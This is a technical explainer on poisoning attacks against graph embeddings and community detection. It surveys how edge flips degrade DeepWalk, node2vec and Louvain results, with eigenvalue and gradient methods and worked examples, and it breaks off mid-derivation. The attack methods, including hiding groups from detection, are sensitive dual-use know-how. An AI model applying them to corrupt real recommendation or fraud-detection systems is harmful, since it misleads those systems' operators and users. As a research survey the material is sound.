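# Poisoning Unsupervised Graph Embeddings and Community Detection

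## Graph embeddings, communities and what an attacker can change

Graph poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a network's links so that an algorithm fitted to the network afterwards gives a wrong result. The algorithms discussed here learn only from the pattern of links, without labels marking which accounts are fraudulent or which papers belong to which field. Some turn every node into a short vector, called a node embedding, which other programs use to recommend products, suggest friends or classify accounts. Others sort the nodes into communities, which are groups with more links among their members than expected by chance. Anyone who can create links can interfere with both kinds of algorithm, and links on the web are often easy to create. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* that spammers can easily create fake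 followers.

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join some pairs of them. A node's degree is the number of edges that touch it. The adjacency matrix represents the graph as a table with one row and one column per node, where an entry is 1 if an edge joins the two nodes and 0 if not. If edges have no direction, each edge appears twice, once in each node's row.

A six-node graph illustrates most of what follows. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and a single edge between 3 and 4 joins the two. The graph has seven edges. Nodes 3 and 4 have degree 3 and the other four have degree 2, so the degrees add up to 14, twice the number of edges. Row 3 of the adjacency matrix is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. An edge flip adds a missing edge or removes an existing one, which changes two entries of the matrix from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

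### From walks to vectors

Word embeddings rely on the observation that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) applied this idea to graphs by treating each node as a word and a random walk along the edges as a sentence.

DeepWalk begins by giving every node a random vector of a chosen length. It then goes through the nodes in shuffled order and starts a walk at each. At every step, the walk moves to a neighbour of the current node, chosen uniformly at random, until it reaches a fixed length. On the six-node graph, one walk might run 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A window slides along the walk, centred on each node in turn, and the other nodes in the window are that node's context. With a window of two steps either side, node 3 has the context 1, 2, 4 and 5. For each pair of a centre node and a context node, the algorithm adjusts the vectors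 slightly so that the centre node's vector better predicts the context node. It repeats the whole pass several times with fresh walks.

"Predicts better" has an exact meaning. In the form that Grover and Leskovec later used, the probability of meeting node u near node v is

Pr(u | v) = exp(f(u) · f(v)) / Σ exp(f(x) · f(v)),

where f(v) is the vector of v, the dot is the inner product of two vectors, and the sum runs over every node x in the graph. Training pushes this probability up for pairs that the walks produced. A sum over every node is too slow for a large graph, so Perozzi and colleagues placed the nodes at the leaves of a binary tree and replaced one enormous choice with a short series of two-way choices. Later implementations mostly contrast each true context node with a few random ones, a shortcut known as negative sampling.

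Nodes that turn up in the same contexts end up with similar vectors. In the example, a walk standing on node 3 crosses to the other triangle one time in three, and a walk standing on node 1 or 2 cannot cross at all on its next step. Nodes 1 and 2 therefore share nearly all their contexts, and node 6 shares few of them. (DeepWalk is also equivalent, under certain assumptions, to factorising a matrix, which lets an attacker estimate the damage without sampling any walks.)

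node2vec (Grover and Leskovec, 2016), a relative of DeepWalk that recurs in the attack literature, chooses each step of a walk based on the previous node as well as the current one. If a walk has just gone from node 2 to node 3, returning to 2 has weight 1/p, moving to node 1, which is also a neighbour of 2, has weight 1, and moving away to node 4 has weight 1/q. A low q sends walks outward, while a high q keeps them close to their starting node. With p = q = 1, the method reduces to DeepWalk's uniform walk. node2vec remains in use, for example in *Citation Recommendation using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025), which uses it to represent papers in a citation network.

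*LINE* (Tang, Qu and colleagues, 2015) does not use walks. It trains one set of vectors to bring linked nodes together and a second set to bring together nodes with the same neighbours, then concatenates each node's two vectors. Nodes 1 and 4 in the example have no edge between them but share node 3 as a neighbour, so only the second set reflects their similarity.

All of these methods fit the vectors without considering the downstream task, such as predicting links or classifying nodes, which comes later and may be someone else's. The user can therefore fit the vectors once and reuse them, but an attacker who corrupts them can damage several tasks at once without knowing which ones the owner has in mind.

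### Modularity and the Louvain algorithm

Community detection needs a way to tell a good division of a graph from a bad one. The obvious score is the share of edges that fall inside groups, but it has a fatal flaw, which Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, spelled out: putting every node into one group gives a perfect score and no information. Their remedy was to subtract the share that would fall inside the groups by chance. In the notation of Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, with m here standing for the number of edges in the graph, modularity is

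Q = sum over groups of [edges inside / m − (total degree / 2m)²].

The second term comes from imagining that we cut every edge in half, leaving 2m loose ends, and rejoin the ends at random. Each node keeps its degree. A group's share of the loose ends is its total degree divided by 2m, and the chance that both ends of a new edge land in the group is roughly the square of this share.

Each triangle in the six-node graph has three edges inside and a total degree of 7, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or 0.179, and the split into triangles scores Q = 0.357. Moving node 3 into the wrong group lowers the score to 0.122, and treating the whole graph as one group gives 0. Newman and Girvan found that networks with strong communities typically score between about 0.3 and 0.7. Fortunato and Barthélemy warn that random graphs can also reach high values, so a score means little unless compared with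 that of a random graph of the same size.

Finding the division with the highest Q is computationally hard, so practical programs look for a good one. The best known is the Louvain algorithm, from *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008). It starts with every node in its own group. It then takes each node in turn, calculates how much Q would rise if the node joined each neighbouring group, and makes the move that raises Q the most, if any does. From the formula for Q, the gain when a lone node joins a group is e/m − Dk/(2m²), where e is the number of edges from the node to the group, D is the group's total degree and k is the node's degree.

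On the six-node graph, Q starts at −0.173. Node 1 joins node 2, which raises Q by 0.102. Joining node 3 would raise it by only 0.082, because node 3 has a higher degree and an edge to it is less surprising. Node 3 then joins nodes 1 and 2, for a gain of 0.163. Moving node 4 into that triangle would lower Q by 0.071, so it joins node 5 instead. Node 6 would give node 4 the same gain, so some fixed rule has to break the tie. Node 5 then leaves node 4 for node 6, where the gain is larger. In the second round, node 4 joins nodes 5 and 6, which brings Q to 0.357.

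When moving any single node no longer raises Q, Louvain collapses each group into one node, keeps the edges between groups as weighted edges, and runs the same procedure on the smaller graph. For the two triangles this second pass changes nothing, since merging them would take Q back to 0. On a large graph it merges small communities into larger ones. Blondel and colleagues processed a web graph of 118 million nodes in 152 minutes, and on the call records of 2.6 million Belgian mobile phone customers they found 36 communities with more than 10,000 members. In all but one of these, over 85% of the members spoke the same language. The algorithm grouped them this way without any language data, which suggests why a group might wish to stay undetected.

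Two weaknesses of the method matter for judging attacks on it. *Community as a Vague Operator* (2022), a critical study of community detection, describes Louvain as a greedy algorithm: it takes the best move on offer at each step, and so it can stop at a division that is merely better than its near neighbours. The result also depends on the order in which it visits the nodes. Blondel and colleagues' early tests indicated that the order hardly affects the final score, but two divisions with nearly equal scores can still put particular nodes in different groups. If a group changes after an edge flip, then, the flip may not be the cause. (Leiden, a successor to Louvain, adds a guarantee that communities are well connected.)

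The other weakness lies in modularity itself. Fortunato and Barthélemy considered a ring of 30 cliques, each with five fully connected nodes and a single edge to the next clique. The natural division into 30 groups scores 0.876, but pairing adjacent cliques scores 0.888, so a perfect optimiser would return the wrong answer. Louvain finds the cliques on its first pass and merges them on its second. Small groups can disappear into their neighbours even without an attacker. Even so, *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (2023), a retrospective by Louvain's developers that reuses their original title, notes that practitioners often treat community detection and modularity optimisation as the same thing.

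### Goals, budget and knowledge

An attack on any of these methods has a goal, a limit on what the attacker may change, and an assumption about what the attacker can see. Published results differ on all three, so a success rate means little unless all three are reported with it.

Availability attacks aim to make results worse overall, for example by making a shop's recommendations useless. Integrity attacks aim to change the result for chosen nodes or pairs, as when a seller wants the shop to recommend one product to one set of customers. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) drew this distinction in *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* for link prediction, the task of guessing which pairs of nodes have a missing or future edge. Bojchevski and Günnemann call availability attacks general and integrity attacks targeted.

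*Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines two integrity attacks on a chosen set of nodes. A splitting attack targets nodes that the algorithm had put in one community and succeeds if no single community still contains them all. A merging attack targets nodes from different communities and succeeds if one community now contains them all. Separating one member from a group of fifty therefore counts as a successful split, whereas a merge has to capture every node in the set. In community hiding, a chosen group rewires edges so that the algorithm no longer returns it as a community, which can be done by scattering the group across communities or absorbing it into a larger one.

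The budget is the number of edge flips the attacker may make. Even a small budget allows a vast number of attacks. The six-node graph has 15 pairs of nodes, so 15 single flips are possible, and there are 105 ways to make two. Cora, a citation network of 2,810 papers in the version that Bojchevski and Günnemann attacked, has almost four million pairs and about eight trillion ways to flip two of them. No attacker can try them all, and much of the technical work in this field is about estimating the effect of a flip with little computation.

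Counting flips also treats them all as equally easy, which they rarely are. Following a stranger takes one click, but deleting a friendship between two strangers requires control of one of their accounts. Restrictions on which edges an attacker can change are therefore more informative about a deployed system than the number of flips. Jia and colleagues consider an attacker who runs fake or compromised accounts and rewires the edges among them. Sun and colleagues separate direct attacks, which can change edges that touch either node of the target pair, from indirect attacks, which cannot. If the target is the pair 1 and 6, adding an edge between 1 and 5 is direct and adding one between 2 and 5 is indirect. Bojchevski and Günnemann ran some of their tests with 10%, 25% or 50% of the nodes off limits to the attacker.

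To measure vulnerability in the worst case, Bojchevski and Günnemann assume an attacker who sees the whole graph and knows the model. *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering* (Chen, Monrose and colleagues, 2017) compares three levels of attacker knowledge. The minimal attacker has only public information and the part of the graph it controls. The moderate attacker also has a stand-in graph, such as traffic from a university network, and the perfect attacker has the defender's actual data. The paper assumes that attackers at all three levels know the algorithm and its settings, because designers often publish them.

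An attacker who cannot see the real system can optimise against a stand-in, or surrogate, model and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that edge flips computed on one model also harm another. A spam filter can score an email from that email alone, so a spammer can check each rewording, but a node's vector or community also depends on other nodes' edges. Chen and colleagues call the first kind of feature local and the second global, and they note that an attacker with an incomplete view of the graph cannot reliably compute global features. Transfer between models on the same graph is therefore weaker evidence about real attacks than it looks, because the attacker still needed the graph to compute the flips.

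### Poisoning or evasion?

Security researchers usually classify attacks on learned models by when they occur. A poisoning attack alters the data before the model is trained, while an evasion attack alters an input to an already trained model without changing the model itself. For example, a spammer might reword a message to get past an existing filter.

This assumes separate data for fitting and judging, but the methods above use the same graph for both. DeepWalk produces vectors only for the nodes in the graph it is fitted to, and Louvain groups only the nodes in its input graph. To assess a new account, the operator has to add the account and its edges to the graph and refit at least the part near the change. A fraudster who adds a few edges to look respectable therefore also changes the training data for everyone else.

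Researchers use different names for attacks that change a graph's edges before an algorithm processes it. Bojchevski and Günnemann call their attack poisoning because the owner learns the embedding after the attack. The attacker looks for the set of edge flips that maximizes the embedding's error, given that the owner will then choose the vectors that minimize it on the altered graph. Chen and colleagues also change edges before an algorithm clusters the graph, but they call their attack exploratory. The term comes from a taxonomy by Huang and colleagues, in which causative attacks pollute training data and exploratory attacks evade a deployed system. Chen and colleagues use it because the malware detector they studied has a second stage, a classifier that inspects each cluster. They assume that the detector's owner trained this classifier on clean data and chose the clustering settings using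 clean labels.

The attack in Chen and colleagues' study poisons the clustering, which is refitted to the altered graph, and evades the classifier behind it, which stays fixed. An experiment that alters the graph but keeps the old embedding vectors measures very little, since the owner will fit new ones. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore retrained DeepWalk after choosing which edges to flip and reported the performance of the new embedding.

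### Average precision and F1

Experiments on embeddings mostly report damage as a fall in one of two scores. One is average precision, which suits link prediction. The tester hides some true edges, mixes them with pairs that have no edge, and ranks all the pairs by the similarity of their vectors. At each true edge in the ranking, the tester computes precision, the share of true edges among the pairs down to that point, and then averages these values. A perfect ranking scores 1. If two true edges and two false ones are ranked true, false, true, false, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, and the average is 0.83. If an attack changes the order to false, true, false, true, the average drops to 0.5.

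A random ranking of a long list scores roughly the share of true edges in it, so the floor depends on the mix of true and false pairs. Sun and colleagues used equal numbers of each, which puts the floor near 0.5, while Bojchevski and Günnemann used three false pairs for each true one, which puts it near 0.25. A ten-point drop therefore doesn't mean the same thing in both papers.

F1 suits classification and is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For a given class, precision is the share of the nodes assigned to it that belong there, and recall is the share of its true members that the classifier found. If a class has ten members and the classifier assigns eight nodes to it, six of them correctly, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. With many classes, macro-F1 averages the classes' separate scores, so a small class counts as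 much as a large one. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all classes before computing the score, so large classes dominate it and an attack that ruins one small class may barely change it.

Clean scores can be low. Grover and Leskovec reported in 2016 a macro-F1 of 0.258 for node2vec and 0.211 for DeepWalk on a network of 10,312 bloggers with 39 possible interests, when half the bloggers were labelled for training. A fall of 0.05 would be a large loss on this task but a modest one on a task where the clean score is 0.8. Both measures average over many nodes or pairs, so they suit availability attacks. An integrity attack can succeed completely on its one target and leave both measures almost unchanged, so for such attacks Sun and colleagues report the change in the target pair's similarity score.

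## How one changed edge alters a random-walk embedding

Most edges matter little to a random-walk embedding. In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) deleted half the edges of four networks at random, and node classification accuracy fell by an average of only 9.6 points for DeepWalk and 9.8 for node2vec. An attacker limited to a few hundred edge flips therefore needs to find the rare ones that do far more harm than average. Trying them all is too slow. If fitting an embedding took one minute, testing each possible flip on Cora individually would take seven and a half years. The attacks below use a short formula instead of fitting an embedding for each flip.

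### The attacker's two-level problem

Bojchevski and Günnemann write the attacker's task as one optimisation inside another. Let A be the adjacency matrix of the clean graph, Â the altered one, and Z the table of node vectors. The loss L(Â, Z) measures how badly the vectors fit the graph. With a budget of B flips, the attacker's problem is to

maximise L(Â, Z*) over Â, where Z* is the Z that minimises L(Â, Z),

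and Â must be symmetric and differ from A in exactly 2B entries. The inner problem is the owner's training run, and every candidate Â needs its own.

Attacks on image classifiers usually avoid such searches by using a gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a tiny change in each input value. DeepWalk's sampling step prevents this because a walk either crosses an edge or does not, so the list of sampled walks changes in jumps, which have no derivative. Sampling also makes the loss noisy. Two runs on the same graph produce different walks and vectors, and the difference can easily exceed the effect of flipping one edge.

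### DeepWalk as matrix factorisation

Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017) provided a way to avoid sampling in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization* by working out what DeepWalk's training converges to when the walks are very long. They analysed the version with negative sampling, in which each node has one vector as a centre and another as a context.

Consider one pair of nodes, and let z be the inner product of the first node's vector with the second node's context vector. Training pushes z up each time the pair occurs in a window and down each time the pair comes up as a random contrast. If the first happens p times and the second q times, training maximises

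p log g(z) + q log g(−z), where g(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives z = log(p/q), so the best inner product is the logarithm of how often the pair occurs relative to how often it appears as a contrast. This assumes the vectors have enough dimensions for each pair's inner product to take its own best value.

Long walks make p and q predictable. Let P be the transition matrix, which is the adjacency matrix with each row divided by that node's degree. Entry (i, j) of P is the chance that a walk at node i steps to node j, and the same entry of Pʳ is the chance that it stands on j after r steps. Let D be the diagonal matrix of degrees, m the number of edges, w the window size and b the number of random contrasts per true pair. As the walks grow longer, p/q approaches the corresponding entry of

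M = (2m / bw) (P + P² + … + Pʷ) D⁻¹.

DeepWalk therefore fits two tables of vectors so that their inner products reproduce log M, with the logarithm taken entry by entry. This factorises log M without constructing the matrix.

In the two-triangle graph, with a window of two steps and one contrast per pair, the entry of M for nodes 1 and 2 is 2.33, so they appear together more than twice as often as expected by chance. The entry for nodes 3 and 4, the ends of the connecting edge, is 0.78. For nodes 1 and 6, which no two-step walk connects, the entry is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by replacing every entry below 1 with 1 before taking logarithms. In this small example, every entry that links the triangles is below 1, so the replacement erases all connection between them.

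The result needs an undirected, connected graph that is not bipartite (a bipartite graph splits into two sets with edges only between them, so a walk keeps alternating between the sets). It is also exact only in the limit of long walks, and Qiu and colleagues point out that walks of practical length leave a gap between the sampled frequencies and the exact ones. When they factorised the exact matrix, micro-F1 on the blogger network with 10% of nodes labelled was 38.4%, against 29.3% for DeepWalk. An attack computed from M thus targets an idealised DeepWalk that differs noticeably from the program people run. LINE's second set of vectors corresponds to the same matrix with a window of one. node2vec has a similar expression, but its probabilities over triples of nodes take a lot of time and memory to compute and store, so attackers mostly do their calculations on DeepWalk.

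Factorisation gives the attacker the outcome of the inner problem without solving it. Any matrix is a sum of layers, each the product of one column and one row, with a non-negative weight called a singular value. Sort the singular values in decreasing order, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_N, where N is the number of nodes. Vectors of length K can reproduce K layers. The best choice is the first K, and the smallest achievable error is

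L(Â, Z*) = √(σ²_{K+1} + … + σ²_N).

The discarded singular values give the owner's best possible loss, so the attacker can calculate it without sampling walks or computing vectors. Bojchevski and Günnemann measure damage by this loss, so an attack is more successful the less accurately K numbers per node can describe the graph.

### The effect of one flip on an eigenvalue

Recomputing the singular values for every flip would still take far too long. Bojchevski and Günnemann avoid this by working with a simpler set of numbers, the solutions of

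A u = λ D u.

Here u is a list with one value per node, called an eigenvector, and λ is its eigenvalue. Dividing both sides by the degrees shows that replacing each node's value with the average of its neighbours' values multiplies every value in the list by λ. Every λ lies between −1 and 1, and the largest is always 1, the eigenvalue of the list in which all values are equal.

After r steps of a walk, the factor is λʳ, so a window of size w contributes s(λ) = λ + λ² + … + λʷ. With a window of five, an eigenvalue of 1 gives 5, one of 0.795 gives 2.65, and one of −0.629 gives −0.42. Qiu and colleagues describe this as a filter that keeps large positive eigenvalues and suppresses the rest. They also prove a bound which implies that, if we leave out the logarithm, the i-th largest singular value of M is at most (2m / bw) × |s(λ)| / d_min, where |s(λ)| is the i-th largest such value and d_min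 is the smallest degree in the graph.

It remains to find how a flip changes λ. Suppose that A changes by ΔA and D by ΔD, and that u and λ change by Δu and Δλ. Substituting these into the equation and dropping every product of two small changes leaves

A Δu + ΔA u = λ D Δu + λ ΔD u + Δλ D u.

Now multiply from the left by uᵀ, the same list written as a row. Because A is symmetric, uᵀA Δu equals λ uᵀD Δu, so the two terms containing the unknown Δu cancel. If u is scaled so that uᵀDu = 1, what is left is

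Δλ = uᵀ(ΔA − λ ΔD)u.

A flip between nodes i and j changes two entries of A and the two degrees by the same amount, +1 for an addition and −1 for a removal. The estimate becomes

Δλ = ±(2 u_i u_j − λ(u_i² + u_j²)).

The expression uses only two entries of u, so the time needed to evaluate it does not depend on the size of the graph. The first term comes from the edge itself and the second from the change in the two degrees. For λ = 1, all entries of u are equal and the terms cancel, which is correct because the largest eigenvalue cannot change. For λ close to 1, the expression is nearly ∓(u_i − u_j)², so an added edge lowers the eigenvalue most when it joins nodes whose entries in u are very different.

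Qiu and colleagues obtained the same eigenvalues from the matrix D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), where flipping one edge rescales all the entries in the rows and columns of both nodes. When A and D are on separate sides of the equation, as in Au = λDu, the flip only adds a small term to each matrix.

### Two flips on the two-triangle graph

The six-node graph has the eigenvalues 1, 0.795, −0.167, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.629. The eigenvector for 0.795 separates the triangles, with values of 0.315 at nodes 1 and 2, 0.186 at node 3, −0.186 at node 4 and −0.315 at nodes 5 and 6. At node 1, the average over the neighbours is (0.315 + 0.186)/2 = 0.250, which is 0.795 times 0.315. An eigenvalue this high means that the starting triangle's effect on a walk's position fades slowly.

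Suppose the attacker adds a second edge between the triangles, from node 1 to node 6. Their values have opposite signs, so both terms of the estimate are negative:

Δλ = 2 × 0.315 × (−0.315) − 0.795 × (0.315² + 0.315²) = −0.36.

If the attacker instead removes the edge between nodes 1 and 2, the terms nearly cancel:

Δλ = −(2 × 0.315² − 0.795 × 2 × 0.315²) = −0.04.

The estimated ranking is correct, since a second connection mixes the triangles far more than a missing side does, but the sizes of the changes are estimated poorly. The estimated eigenvalue after the addition is 0.44, while the exact value is 0.577, a fall of 0.22. After the removal, the exact value is 0.737, a fall of 0.06.

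The formula's error for the added edge has two sources. It does not divide by the new value of uᵀDu, which rises from 1 to 1.198 because the degrees of nodes 1 and 6 rise from 2 to 3. Dividing by 1.198 gives 0.498. The rest of the error arises because the formula treats the eigenvector as fixed, when it changes considerably. In the new graph, nodes 1 and 3 each have a neighbour on the other side and both have the value 0.204, while node 2 has 0.354, so node 1 now resembles node 3 instead of node 2.

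The attack's score depends on the discarded eigenvalues, not on the second eigenvalue. With two-dimensional vectors, a window of two, one negative sample and exact eigenvalues, the upper bound on the loss is 1.56 for the clean graph, 1.59 after the addition and 2.07 after the removal. The removal scores higher because it lowers the smallest degree from 2 to 1, which doubles the bound. If the smallest degree had stayed at 2, the bound would have been 1.04, below that of the clean graph. In a network that already contains nodes with a single edge, the smallest degree stays at 1, so a removal does not double the bound this way. The example shows that a flip can mix two communities thoroughly while barely changing the loss.

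### Why the estimate improves on large graphs

The scaling condition uᵀDu = 1 spreads a fixed total over all the edge ends in the graph. If the entries of u are of similar size, each u_i² is about 1/(2m), which is 1/14 in the six-node graph and about 1/16,000 in Cora, which has roughly 8,000 edges. The effect of one flip on an eigenvalue shrinks in the same proportion. The terms that the formula drops shrink faster because they are products of two small changes. An eigenvector concentrated on a small, almost detached cluster is an exception. Its entries stay large however big the rest of the graph is, so the formula is about as inaccurate there as in the six-node graph.

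Milanese, Sun and Nishikawa (2010), in *Approximating Spectral Impact of Structural Perturbations in Large Networks*, tested the ordinary version of the estimate on the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. In one random and three real networks, they used the first-order formula to predict which of two edges would change that eigenvalue more if removed. The predictions were correct for between 96.9% and 99.3% of pairs.

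Their analysis also shows that the estimate is unreliable when eigenvalues are nearly tied, because the next term in the expansion has the gap between the eigenvalue and each of the others in its denominator. The largest eigenvalue is often well separated from the rest, but the ones that an embedding discards are not. Cora has 2,810 eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so consecutive eigenvalues are less than 0.001 apart on average. The six-node graph has an exact tie, because −0.5 occurs once for each triangle. For the edge between nodes 1 and 6, the formula gives changes of 0.125 and 0.125 if we use one eigenvector per triangle, but −0.125 and 0.375 if we use their sum and difference, which are equally valid. The total is 0.25 either way. Since the loss sums contributions from many discarded eigenvalues, errors of this kind partly cancel.

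### The greedy algorithm

With the formula in hand, Bojchevski and Günnemann choose their flips as follows.

1. Compute all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the clean graph once.
2. Draw up a list of candidates. For removals, this is every edge except one randomly chosen edge per node, kept so that no node ends up isolated. For additions, it is a random sample of unconnected pairs, 20,000 in their experiments.
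3. For each candidate, estimate the new value of every eigenvalue, convert it with s(λ), sort the results and compute the bound on the loss from those beyond the first K.
4. Take the B candidates with the highest estimated loss and flip them all.

The first step takes time proportional to N × |E|, where |E| is the number of edges. Scoring C candidates takes time proportional to C × N log N, mostly for sorting. Calculating the changes in the eigenvalues took a few seconds on the networks studied. Each candidate's score is independent of the others, so many processors can share the work.

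The sample of 20,000 covers about 0.5% of the pairs in Cora. It will almost certainly miss the best addition, but it should contain around 20 of the best 4,000. The loss from sampling is therefore probably modest when many pairs are nearly as good as the best.

Scoring every flip against the clean graph also ignores how flips interact. Two new edges at the same node may do less together than their separate scores suggest. Bojchevski and Günnemann tried recomputing the exact eigenvalues periodically during the selection and found no benefit. For additions, they also tried adding several times more random edges than the budget allowed and then using the scores to remove the surplus. This worked better than ranking the additions directly.

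### How close is the estimated loss to the real one?

The score estimates the eigenvalues, replaces singular values with upper bounds and drops the logarithm. Dropping the logarithm is the least theoretically justified of these approximations. Taking a logarithm entry by entry changes a matrix's singular values in a way that no available tool can analyse, as both Qiu and colleagues and Bojchevski and Günnemann acknowledge. Qiu and colleagues prove that the truncated logarithm never increases the distance between two matrices. But the logarithm of a rank-K matrix usually has a rank much higher than K, so the proof gives no formula for the discarded part. Maximising an upper bound is also risky, because the bound can rise while the quantity it bounds stays the same.

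Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore checked the chain empirically. For 5,000 random flips on Cora, the error in the estimated eigenvalues was several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues. This is limited support, because the true change on a graph of that size is also tiny compared with the eigenvalue, and a formula that always predicted no change would pass a similar test.

Their second, more informative check compared the estimated loss with the actual loss, which includes the logarithm, for 20,000 random candidate flips on Cora. The correlation was 0.90 with vectors of length 32, and they report that the result also holds for lengths 64 and 128. Dropping the logarithm evidently distorts the scores of ordinary flips only slightly. However, the attack uses only the very top of the ranking, and a high correlation over random candidates is weak evidence that the best few hundred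 are in the right order.

The same comparison for a gradient version of the attack gave a correlation of 0.11. That version applies the eigenvalue estimate directly to the truncated log M and differentiates with respect to the entries of A. Keeping the logarithm ought to be an advantage, but a gradient describes an infinitesimal change in an entry, whereas flipping an edge changes the entry by a whole unit. This version also needs the full N × N table in memory, which makes it impractical for large graphs.

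Even the exact loss is only a proxy for harm. Among Bojchevski and Günnemann's simple baselines, removing edges between high-degree nodes raised the loss the most, but it did not damage node classification the most.

*Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (Chang, Rong and colleagues, 2021) extends the discarded-eigenvalue idea beyond DeepWalk. It uses the same estimate, divided by uᵀDu so that u can have any scale. It treats LINE, DeepWalk and several graph neural networks, which compute each node's vector by combining those of its neighbours, as different filters on the same eigenvalues. For example, a two-layer network of the simplest kind multiplies each component by (λ + 1)², while DeepWalk uses the average of the powers of λ. This could explain why attacks transfer between models, since a flip that shifts the eigenvalues shifts the input to every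 such filter. The damage can still differ between models because the filters weight the same eigenvalue differently. The paper derives its loss for a model whose parameters stay as they were on the clean graph, and leaves the theory of poisoning, where the owner retrains the model, to future work.

### Attacking one node or pair

Eigenvalues describe the graph as a whole. For an integrity attack, the attacker has to know where particular vectors will move, and that requires the eigenvectors. The equation that gave Δλ also gives Δu if we solve for it instead of cancelling it:

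Δu = −(A − λD)⁺ (ΔA − Δλ D − λ ΔD) u.

The formula uses the pseudo-inverse, written ⁺, because A − λD has no ordinary inverse when (A − λD)u = 0. For the edge between nodes 1 and 6, the formula changes the values at nodes 1, 2 and 3 from 0.31, 0.31 and 0.19 to 0.19, 0.41 and 0.24. The exact new values are 0.20, 0.35 and 0.20, so all three changes are in the right direction, but those at nodes 2 and 3 are much too large.

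The pseudo-inverse takes a lot of computation, but it does not depend on the flip, so Bojchevski and Günnemann compute it once for each eigenvalue they need and reuse it for every candidate. This brings the calculation down to a few minutes. They then build a stand-in embedding by multiplying each estimated eigenvector by its s(λ). Each row of the result is one node's predicted vector after the flip. They used the stand-in only to choose flips, but in their tests it performed about as well on downstream tasks as the usual factorisation.

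For node classification, Bojchevski and Günnemann consider flipping every node pair that includes the target. They train a classifier on the clean embedding and apply it to the vector predicted for the target after each flip. The score is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable wrong class, averaged over ten classifiers. A negative score means the target is misclassified, and the attack chooses the flips with the lowest scores. In practice, the owner would retrain the classifier as well as the embedding, which adds a third level to the optimization problem. Bojchevski and Günnemann leave that to future work.

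For link prediction, the attacker has a set of target pairs and may flip any pair outside that set. Each candidate flip is scored by the average precision on the target pairs under the predicted vectors, and the attacker again chooses the flips with the lowest scores. The attacker must know the target pairs for this attack and have labels for the classification attack, but needs only the graph for the general attack.

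### Following a gradient and rounding at the end

Sun and colleagues start from the same factorisation but use gradients to optimise the attack. They let every entry of the adjacency matrix take any value between 0 and 1 and adjust the entries in small steps. In an integrity attack, the objective is the similarity of the target pair. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to reduce the total similarity of the true edges in the test set minus that of the false ones. After each step, the algorithm sets any entry below 0 to 0 and any entry above 1 to 1.

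Each step needs the effect of an entry of A on the node vectors. Let X_i be the vector of node i, Y_j the context vector of node j, and Z_ij the entry of the log matrix that their inner product should match. At the owner's optimum, X_i is the least-squares solution given the context vectors, so

Σ_j (Z_ij − X_i · Y_j) Y_j = 0.

Differentiating this condition gives

∂X_i / ∂Z_ij = (Σ_j Y_j Y_jᵀ)⁻¹ Y_j,

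with the context vectors held fixed. The chain rule then connects the objective to X, X to the log matrix and the log matrix to A. The retraining is built into the optimality condition, so the attacker does not have to run it for each possible flip.

To simplify the last link of the chain, Sun and colleagues treat the degrees and the total number of edges as constants. The eigenvalue formula shows what this can cost. Without its degree term, the formula predicts a fall of 0.198 in the second eigenvalue both for adding the edge between nodes 1 and 6 and for removing the one between nodes 1 and 2. Two flips with very different effects would look equally good. (For the addition alone, the cruder figure happens to be closer to the true fall of 0.22.)

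Absent edges cause another difficulty because the factorisation omits zero entries, so a missing edge receives no gradient and the attack could never add it. Sun and colleagues start such entries at a small value, for example 0.001. For LINE, the derivative of the log entry with respect to A_ij is 1/A_ij, which is 1,000 at that starting value and 1 for an existing edge. The first steps therefore depend heavily on the starting value, which is arbitrary.

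The result is a table of fractional edges, which an attacker cannot add to a real network. The attacker rounds it by adding the absent edges with values closest to 1, or deleting the existing edges with values closest to 0, until the budget runs out. Many values may have moved only slightly, and a combination of fractional changes that worked well may not work once a few become full changes and the rest are undone. Rounding every few steps would reduce this error, but Sun and colleagues note that it can take longer to converge, and they round once at the end.

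Bojchevski and Günnemann measured their correlation of 0.11 for a single gradient of the overall loss at the clean graph. The figure does not carry over directly to the method of Sun and colleagues, which takes many steps towards a specific prediction task and chose flips that lowered average precision on benchmark graphs far more than random ones. *IGA-LWP* (2026) still uses gradients from a surrogate model, in this case to attack the prediction of edge weights. When the altered graphs were passed to DeepWalk and node2vec, errors rose more than under the two simpler attacks used for comparison.

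## How changed edges lower modularity, and why that need not hide a group

Modularity has a short formula, so an attacker can calculate exactly how one edge flip changes it, without the approximations that embeddings require. Many attacks on community detection choose the flips that lower modularity most, assuming that this will also make the detected groups worse.

Hold the division fixed. Let I be the number of edges inside its groups and S the sum of the squares of the groups' total degrees. With m edges in the graph,

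Q = I/m − S/(4m²).

Deleting an edge inside a group of total degree D lowers I and m by 1 and D by 2, so S falls by 4D − 4:

Q after deletion = (I − 1)/(m − 1) − (S − 4D + 4)/(4(m − 1)²).

Adding an edge between groups of total degrees D₁ and D₂ leaves I alone and raises m, D₁ and D₂ by 1:

Q after addition = I/(m + 1) − (S + 2D₁ + 2D₂ + 2)/(4(m + 1)²).

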